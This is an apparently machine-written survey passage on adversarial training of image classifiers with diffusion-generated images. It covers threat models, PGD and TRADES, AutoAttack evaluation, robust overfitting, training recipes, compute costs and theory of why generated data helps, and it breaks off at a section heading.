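# Images Generated by Diffusion Models in Adversarial Training and Their Effect on Robustness

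## Adversarial training, its need for data, and diffusion models

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Most of the research has been on image classification, where the training procedure alters each image to fool the classifier before the classifier learns from it. Classifiers trained this way are much harder to fool than ordinary ones, but they need far more training images, and the standard research datasets are small. Since 2021, researchers have made up much of the shortfall with images from diffusion models, which generate an image by transforming random noise step by step. Often the diffusion model is trained on the same small dataset as the classifier, so the process uses no new photographs.

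### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier misclassify it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, gives the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a driving system mistakes for a speed-limit sign.

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on the attacker, called the threat model, because someone who can repaint the whole picture can defeat any classifier. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The ℓ∞ threat model caps the change to each number. Under the usual cap of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of its range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to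 128.

The ℓ2 threat model limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit for pictures of this size is 128/255, or about 0.5 when the numbers run from 0 to 1. An attacker can use all of that to change one number by half its range, or spread it evenly and change every number by little more than 2 levels. Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ threat model contains the other. Changing every number by 8 levels satisfies the ℓ∞ limit but breaks the ℓ2 limit, because the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, while changing one number by 128 levels satisfies the ℓ2 limit but breaks the ℓ∞ limit.

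In both cases the standard assumption is that the attacker knows the classifier completely, including its parameters.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

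Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $S$ the set of changes that the threat model permits. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss on this image the most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

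Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random permitted change and repeats one step several times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which to change each number in the image slightly to raise the loss. Taking only its sign moves every number by the same amount $\eta$. The projection then moves any number that has passed the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each with a limit of 8, then updated the network on the altered images as usual.

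Their case for PGD was empirical. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were closely clustered with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training against a single large gradient step took less computation, but the resulting networks resisted only that step and remained defenceless against PGD. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images.

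*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) examines that loss of ordinary accuracy. It splits the errors under attack into images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change pushes them across. The conflict between accuracy and robustness is clear in a toy case where two classes alternate along a line in stretches exactly as wide as the attacker's reach. The best ordinary classifier is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time in both conditions.

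Their training loss, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, the second penalises predictions that shift under attack, and the weight β sets the balance between them. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term does not contain the label $y$, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

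### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right whatever permitted change an attacker makes. Robust accuracy takes too much computation to measure exactly, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound. A better attack may lower it, and a badly tuned one makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

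PGD on its own turned out to be too easy to satisfy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident. The attack then has no direction to follow, even where adversarial examples exist. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

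- a PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size
- the same variant on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only by querying the network

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found a similar gap in a network of their own, which scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracies from PGD and AutoAttack are therefore not comparable. Robust accuracies below come from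 AutoAttack unless the text names another attack.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers, with perturbations limited to 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for the larger images of ImageNet. It excludes classifiers that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation for every prediction, because these designs often hinder the attack without making the classifier more robust. It also flags entries that used extra data. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and finds that robust models remain well below ordinary ones in clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100.

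Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has as many images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, with about 73,000 training images and a further 531,000 easier ones. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. The classifiers are mostly WideResNets, which are named by depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

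### Robust overfitting

Training for as long as possible usually helps in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it reduces robust accuracy on test images in adversarial training. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, this accuracy, measured under PGD in the ℓ∞ threat model, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named the effect robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

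| Dataset | Limit | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Rice and colleagues found that this let plain PGD training match the published result of TRADES, and concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the algorithmic gains of the preceding years. That conclusion is probably slightly too strong. They chose the stopping point using the test images, whereas Gowal and colleagues used separate validation images and still found TRADES ahead, 51.9% to 50.8%.

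Neither gentler learning-rate schedules nor larger networks removed robust overfitting. Stronger regularisation and heavier distortion of the training images reduced it to varying degrees but gave no better result than early stopping. Only extra data did better. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding 500,000 images from the web eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, and generated images later did the same. This suggests that robust overfitting results more from too few images than from a flaw in the training algorithm.

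A second remedy, weight averaging, appears in nearly all the later work. It keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$, with τ close to 1, and uses the averaged network for testing. Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.73 points with extra web images. The influence of old parameters on the average gradually fades, so the averaged network also gets worse if the underlying network overfits for long enough.

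### The shortage of images in 2020

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification. Labelled images are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that most of the extra images would not need human labels. Robustness requires predictions to stay stable around natural images, and a model can be trained for that stability without knowing what the images show. An ordinary classifier, though easy to fool, is accurate enough on clean images to supply the labels, which are then called pseudo-labels.

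Carmon and colleagues took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures gathered from the web by researchers at MIT and New York University. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection, so the two were an unusually close match. Most of the collection's pictures belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", used its scores to pick 50,000 images for each of the ten classes, and left out anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on the 50,000 original and 500,000 extra images reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, against 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model. The new model's accuracy was later measured at 59.53% under AutoAttack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently used the same collection.

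SVHN allowed a cleaner test of the reasoning about labels because its 531,000 extra images come with true labels. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the images and true labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images.

By October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 classifier, a WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when trained with the extra web images and 57.14% without them, under AutoAttack combined with one further attack. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack figures were 36.88% and 30.03%. In the same study, adding the web images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training from 50.80% to 58.41%. This was higher than the 57.14% of the WRN-70-16 trained on only the original 50,000 images, even though that network was seven times the size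 and used TRADES, weight averaging and a better activation function.

More web images did not always help. The WRN-28-10 reached 57.29% with 200,000 of them, 59.12% with 500,000, and 58.89% with a million. The final drop is no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the extra images did harm, but the gains had clearly stopped. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to relevance, because images further down the ranking look less like anything in CIFAR-10.

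By then the source, 80 Million Tiny Images, was no longer available. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, in *Large image datasets* (2020), had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories. At the end of June 2020 its creators took it offline, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies (VentureBeat, *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*). In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated search built on a list of nouns and said the images were too many and too small to check by hand. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the accuracy of many of the original labels was unclear, though this mattered little to Carmon and colleagues, who had replaced the labels with their own.

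Researchers thus had good evidence that several hundred thousand extra images would improve robustness on CIFAR-10 by seven to nine points, but they had no acceptable source for them. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) proposed generating the images with a model trained only on the original 50,000. Of the four generators compared in the paper, a diffusion model covered the real images most closely.

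### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In the design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in 2020, known as DDPM, training starts from a real image $x_0$, a random noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and a fresh sample of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, which looks like television static. The procedure mixes image and noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

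The factor $a_t$ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is almost intact, and close to 0 at the highest, where only noise remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture and the noise level as input and estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. At low noise levels, the network can estimate the noise well using what it has learned about edges and textures, but at high levels hardly any of the picture is left, and a good estimate depends on what it has learned about how the training images look as a whole.

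To produce a new picture, the sampler starts with pure noise at level 1,000. It uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats the process one level down until it reaches a clean image. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so there is no fixed limit on the number of images. Each image takes a thousand runs of the network. EDM, which Karras and colleagues published in 2022, reorganised the noise levels, the training and the sampling, and needed only 35 runs per image for CIFAR-10. Most of the robustness studies use images from DDPM or EDM.

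An unconditional diffusion model generates unlabeled images, which need pseudo-labels before a classifier can learn from them. A class-conditional model also receives the class of each image as input during training. At sampling time, the user chooses a class, such as "truck", and the generated image is given that label, though it may not look like a truck.

The usual measure of how close generated images come to real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet, and records a list of 2,048 features for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features, and computes the distance between the two summaries:

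$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images. The first term grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one, and the second grows when the generated images vary too little or in the wrong ways. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. On CIFAR-10, DDPM reached an FID of 3.17, and the class-conditional version of EDM reached 1.79.

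FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it cannot assess a single image or its label. It also does not detect copying. A generator that reproduced its training images would get an almost perfect score, but a classifier that already has those images would gain nothing from them.

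## How generated images are added to adversarial training

The basic procedure comes from Gowal and colleagues (2021), who trained an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training images. They used the generator to produce a large set of new images and the classifier to label them, then ran adversarial training on the original and generated images together. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM and changed how the images are labelled, but otherwise used almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). Most later work starts from the settings in the 2023 paper.

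### Making the images

Both groups used published diffusion models for CIFAR-10 and trained their own for CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each model was trained only on the classifier's own training images.

TinyImageNet is a partial exception. Its 200 classes are a subset of ImageNet's, and Gowal and colleagues sampled its extra images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so their TinyImageNet result depends on photographs from outside the dataset. Wang and colleagues reported one result with a generator trained on ImageNet and another with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet.

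Researchers sample the images before they start training the robust classifier. They could in principle draw new images for every batch, but each image takes many runs of the diffusion network, so in practice they sample a large set once and store it. Because the set is finite, a long enough training run will use the same images repeatedly.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used 20 sampling steps, the number that gave the lowest FID. They used 25 steps for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 40 for TinyImageNet. Each EDM step runs the network about twice, so a CIFAR-10 image takes about 40 runs.

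### Labelling and filtering

The DDPM that Gowal and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was unconditional, so they could not choose which class it generated. They pseudo-labelled its images with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and kept sampling until they had 100,000 images for each class. The classifier was trained on the same 50,000 images and had a clean test accuracy of 95.68%. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy was 79.98%, so about a fifth of the pseudo-labels there would be wrong if the classifier has a similar error rate on generated images.

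Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM instead. They generated the same number of images for each class and labelled each image with the class requested, so labelling errors come from the generator rather than a classifier. Class conditioning also gave somewhat better accuracy in their experiments.

Some of the generated sets were filtered with a method adapted from Carmon and colleagues, who used theirs to select web images. To obtain one million CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues generated 500,000 per class, scored them with an ordinary WRN-28-10, and kept the top 20% of each class. They kept every image when they wanted more than a million or worked on SVHN or TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues filtered the images from two weaker generators in this way but not those from DDPM. The generated sets being compared therefore sometimes differ in filtering as well as in generator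 or size.

### Mixing real and generated images

The training objective is a weighted sum of the loss on real images and the loss on generated ones:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim \hat D}\big[\ell_\theta(x,\hat y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the original training set, $\hat D$ the generated set, and $\hat y$ the pseudo-label or requested class. The loss $\ell_\theta$ already includes the attack on the image. Gowal and colleagues wrote the objective with the plain adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues but trained with TRADES, as did Wang and colleagues. The objective is ordinary adversarial training when α = 1 and uses only generated images when α = 0.

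In practice, α is the share of real images in each batch. If α is 0.3, a batch of 512 has about 154 real images and 358 generated ones. Wang and colleagues call α the "original-to-generated ratio", although 0.3 means three real images for every seven generated ones. They used 0.3 with one million generated CIFAR images and 0.2 with more, because those values gave the best accuracy.

Fixing the share of real images in each batch matters because the generated set is so much larger than the real one. If a trainer pooled 50,000 real images with a million generated ones and drew batches at random, on average less than 5% of each batch would be real. With 20 million generated images, the figure would be about 0.25%.

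### One training step

Once a batch is ready, the procedure treats real and generated images alike. It first applies the usual light distortions for CIFAR-10, a small random shift and a random horizontal flip. Wang and colleagues also tried five stronger schemes, including CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. None of the five improved robust accuracy when training included generated images.

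PGD then maximises the second term of the TRADES loss in ten steps of 2/255 each, within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Ten steps can move a pixel value by up to 20 levels, and the permitted range is only 16 levels wide, so the attack can reach any value in that range from any random starting point. Gowal and colleagues also took ten steps but chose them with Adam, a standard optimiser, instead of using the sign of the gradient.

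Training then uses the TRADES loss, which adds the classification error on the clean image to a penalty for differences between the predictions on the clean and attacked versions. Only the classification error depends on the label, so a generated image with a wrong label pushes the classifier towards the wrong class through that term, but the penalty is still useful.

Wang and colleagues also apply label smoothing of 0.1 to the first term. This lowers the target probability for the labelled class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes, which discourages overconfident predictions.

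Finally, the optimiser updates the parameters, and the new values enter the running average with τ = 0.995. This average mostly reflects the last 200 or so updates, which is about two epochs with a batch size of 512 and eight with a batch size of 2,048. PGD attacks a stored image afresh each time it comes up, because the best attack changes with the network.

Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 of the original training images, measured the network's accuracy on them under a 40-step PGD attack after every epoch, and kept the version with the highest accuracy. With 20 million generated images, this selection made almost no difference because the best version came near the end of training.

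### The settings of Wang and colleagues

These are the settings for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Generator | Class-conditional EDM, 20 sampling steps |
| Generated images kept | Top 1 million of 5 million, or all images in larger sets |
| Share of real images | 0.3 with 1 million generated images, 0.2 with more |
| Attack during training | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255, limit 8/255 |
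| Loss | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Weight-averaging decay τ | 0.995 |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
| Learning rate | Initially 0.2, cyclic schedule with cosine annealing |
| Batch size | 512 to 2,048 |
| Classifier | WRN-28-10 or WRN-70-16 with SiLU activations |

For the ℓ2 threat model, the attack takes steps of 32/255 within a limit of 128/255. CIFAR-100 uses the same β as CIFAR-10, while β is 6 for SVHN and 8 for TinyImageNet.

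Most of these numbers have little effect on the results. Wang and colleagues varied β from 2 to 8 for a WRN-28-10 with one million generated images, and robust accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.3% over the same range, so β mainly affects clean accuracy. Removing label smoothing lowered robust accuracy by about half a point. Both effects are small, but larger than the standard deviation of 0.12 points across their five training runs of one configuration.

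Batch size had a larger effect. With five million generated images, raising it from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%. Earlier work without generated images had found that 128 worked best for CIFAR-10, so the best settings for a small dataset are not necessarily the best for a large one.

### Later work with the same recipe

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) kept the ten-step attack, β, label smoothing, weight averaging and optimiser. They added images from two newer generators and retuned the batch size and learning rate for each amount of data. To measure how robustness grows with data, they trained on generated images alone and tried to show each one only once. They trained most of their strongest classifiers on one real image for every seven generated ones.

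Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used the same setup for their CIFAR WideResNets, including the generated images that Wang and colleagues had released. They describe this setup as the state-of-the-art framework for adversarial training, and add a loss term that trains the classifier's internal features to be closer to those of the diffusion model. They also list other papers that build on the setup. A 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues modifies the Kullback–Leibler term of the loss. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

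The details change more when the classifier or dataset is very different. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues followed Wu and colleagues in switching to the Lion optimiser with a much lower learning rate. On ImageNet they still used TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images, but they started from networks with general visual pretraining, generated four million 256-by-256-pixel images, cut the attack to three steps and raised β to 10.

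### How often the classifier sees each image

An epoch is normally one pass through the training data. Adding a million generated images to the 50,000 real ones would make each epoch take 21 times as long, so Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as an epoch, whatever the size of the generated set. If 30% of the images are real, each epoch has 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones.

Over 400 epochs, the classifier processes each of the 50,000 real images about 120 times and each of the million generated images about 14 times, for a total of 6 million real and 14 million generated examples. Without generated images, it would process each real image 400 times in the same amount of training.

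Training for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images and a 0.2 share of real images uses 24 million real images and 96 million generated ones, counting repeats. Each real image appears about 480 times, and each generated one about 5 times.

| Generated images | Epochs | Share of real images | Times each real image appears | Times each generated image appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1 | 400 | – |
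| 1 million | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 14 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 0.2 | 480 | 4.8 |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 1.6 |

These are averages. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues sampled with replacement, so some images could be drawn again before others had been drawn once. If the draws were independent, about a fifth of the 50 million images in the last row were never used to train the classifier.

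In the run with 20 million generated images, each real image appears 100 times as often as each generated one. Each real image also appears more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, yet the large run shows no robust overfitting and the small one overfits badly. Repeating the real images hundreds of times is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting when most of each batch consists of images the network has rarely seen.

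Even when the length of an epoch is fixed, a comparison is fair only if the models train for the same number of epochs. Wang and colleagues trained their strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers for 2,000 epochs or more, while the earlier models without generated images in their comparison trained for at most 200. Longer training would not have helped those earlier models much, because of robust overfitting. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 without generated images for 800 epochs instead of 400, its robust accuracy fell from 54.6% to 53.1%, even with early stopping. Still, part of the gain from generated images comes from the longer training that they make worthwhile, which takes a lot of compute.

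### Costs

Sampling the generated images adds computing time to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues needed 10.92 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors to generate five million CIFAR-10 images, or about 32 images per second on each processor. The time grows in proportion to the number of images and sampling steps. At the same rate, 20 million images take just under two days on the four processors and 50 million take about four and a half. A set of one million images filtered from five million takes as long to sample as the full five million. These times exclude training the diffusion model, which researchers can skip for CIFAR-10 because a trained one is available.

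Storage is a minor concern for small images. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes, so the original training set takes 0.15 gigabytes, a million images take about 3 gigabytes, 20 million about 61, and 50 million about 154. Storage is more of a problem at higher resolution. The four million ImageNet images of Huang and colleagues would take nearly 800 gigabytes uncompressed.

Most of the computation goes into adversarial training itself. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost of one update in forward passes, meaning single runs of the classifier on the batch:

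- An ordinary update costs about 3: one forward pass, and a backward pass that costs as much as two.
- The ten-step attack costs about 21. Each step takes a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass, which only needs the gradient for the image, and one further pass gives the predictions on the clean images.
- The TRADES update costs about 6, because it runs forward and backward through both the clean and the attacked images.

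The total is 27, nine times that of an ordinary update. It is the same for real and generated images, so adding generated images does not slow down an epoch.

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on four A100s at 3.45 minutes per epoch and a WRN-70-16 on eight at 9.93 minutes. The smaller network's 2,400-epoch run with 20 million images therefore takes nearly six days, and the larger network's 2,000-epoch run with 50 million images takes about two weeks. The larger run needs about 2,650 GPU-hours for training and 440 for sampling, so sampling adds roughly a sixth to the training compute, compared with about a third for the smaller run. Newer hardware has shortened training somewhat, and Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100s.

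Because of the computation required, Wang and colleagues did not repeat every experiment to measure the variation between runs, so small differences between single runs in their tables deserve some caution. They released their generated images, as did Gowal and colleagues, so others can use these images without repeating the sampling.

After training, the classifier takes no more compute to run than one trained without generated images. It has the same architecture and number of parameters, and it makes each prediction in one forward pass, without the diffusion model or the generated images.

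Diffusion models can also defend a classifier at test time, in a method called adversarial purification. It adds noise to each incoming image and then uses the diffusion model to remove that noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Wang and colleagues note that each prediction then takes tens of times more computation. The defence also relies on randomness, and Huang and colleagues point out that this reliance has proved vulnerable to attacks tailored to the defence.

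## Theory of when robustness carries over from generated to real images

The theoretical case for extra images starts with two overlapping Gaussian clouds. In the model that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) set up in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has $d$ coordinates:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

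The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, which hides the signal in any single coordinate but not in all $d$ together. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. For this model, Schmidt and colleagues proved the following:

- One labelled example is enough to build an ordinary classifier with an error of at most 1%, with high probability.
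- A linear classifier built from the average of $n$ examples has a robust error of at most 1% once $n$ exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4. Only against very weak attacks, with $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, is one example still enough.
- If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and the noise is at the top of its range, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half. A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well.

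A rough calculation explains the rate. The averaged vector $w$ equals $\theta^*$ plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. Random noise in a test input mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates, but an attacker can push every coordinate in the harmful direction. This lowers the classifier's score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, or about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ as long as noise dominates $w$. The signal adds about $d$ to the score, so it outweighs the attack once $\sqrt n$ exceeds $\varepsilon\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is near $d^{1/4}$, this requires $n$ above $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

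A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. This does not mean that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and photographs are not drawn from Gaussian distributions. The number of examples needed for robustness also depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs no more data than an ordinary one. Handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, resemble this easier case. For colour photographs, the evidence is experimental. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

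The theorem also does not imply that every added example improves every measure. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can raise or lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, depending on the setting.

### The same-data puzzle

Schmidt and colleagues count independent examples from the real distribution. But images from a generator trained on the classifier's own 50,000 images depend only on those images and on random numbers, so they are not independent examples and cannot contain any information about cats or trucks that the training set lacks.

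The likely explanation is that adversarial training leaves some of the information in its training set unused. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, work this out for linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the parameters $\theta_0$ of the best ordinary model depend only on how the output varies with the input. The best robust model has the parameters

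$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\lambda$ depends on the strength of the attack. The formula shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs hardly vary, since even a small attack there is large compared with natural variation. A robust learner therefore needs to know how the inputs are distributed, and unlabelled inputs are as good a source for this as labelled ones.

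Xing and colleagues then split the excess error of the final model into two parts, one caused by wrong pseudo-labels and the other by differences between generated and real inputs. Without an attack, training on unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs reproduces the classifier that supplied the labels, including its mistakes. With an attack, the loss becomes less sensitive to those mistakes, because the attack depends on the new model's parameters rather than that classifier's. The error from wrong pseudo-labels then drops below the whole error of plain adversarial training, and the advantage grows with the strength of the attack. This would explain why pseudo-labelled images help adversarial training much more than ordinary training.

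Xing and colleagues argue that a generator can learn the input distribution better than adversarial training on the same images if it has correct assumptions built in. In their example, coordinates that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and the total covariance beyond distance $k$ falls at least as fast as $k^{-s}$. An estimator that uses this assumption has a squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, compared with $d/n$ for the ordinary sample covariance. With $s=1$, $n=50{,}000$ images and $d=3{,}072$ coordinates, these errors are about 0.0007 and 0.06, ignoring constants. Plain adversarial training cannot use such an assumption directly, but it can learn from samples of a generator that does.

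Diffusion models have built-in assumptions too. DDPM and EDM rely mainly on convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels and apply the same filters across the whole image. This plausibly plays the same role as the weak long-range correlations in the covariance example, but the proof covers only Gaussian data. Xing and colleagues' general theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the training images. They prove the result for a generator trained on the same data only in the covariance example.

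Gowal and colleagues give a less formal answer in their 2021 paper. Crops, flips and similar distortions produce images very close to the originals, so they add little to adversarial training. A good generator produces samples from roughly the same distribution as the training images without duplicating them. In this view, the generator fills gaps between the training images, and the assumptions built into it determine how well it fills them.

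Sampling more images does not correct the generator's errors. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and generated distributions that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of images used to train the diffusion model. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many real images. The paper notes that part of the bound may be coarse, so the bound indicates a trend rather than the actual error of a CIFAR-10 generator.

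### A bound from the distance between distributions

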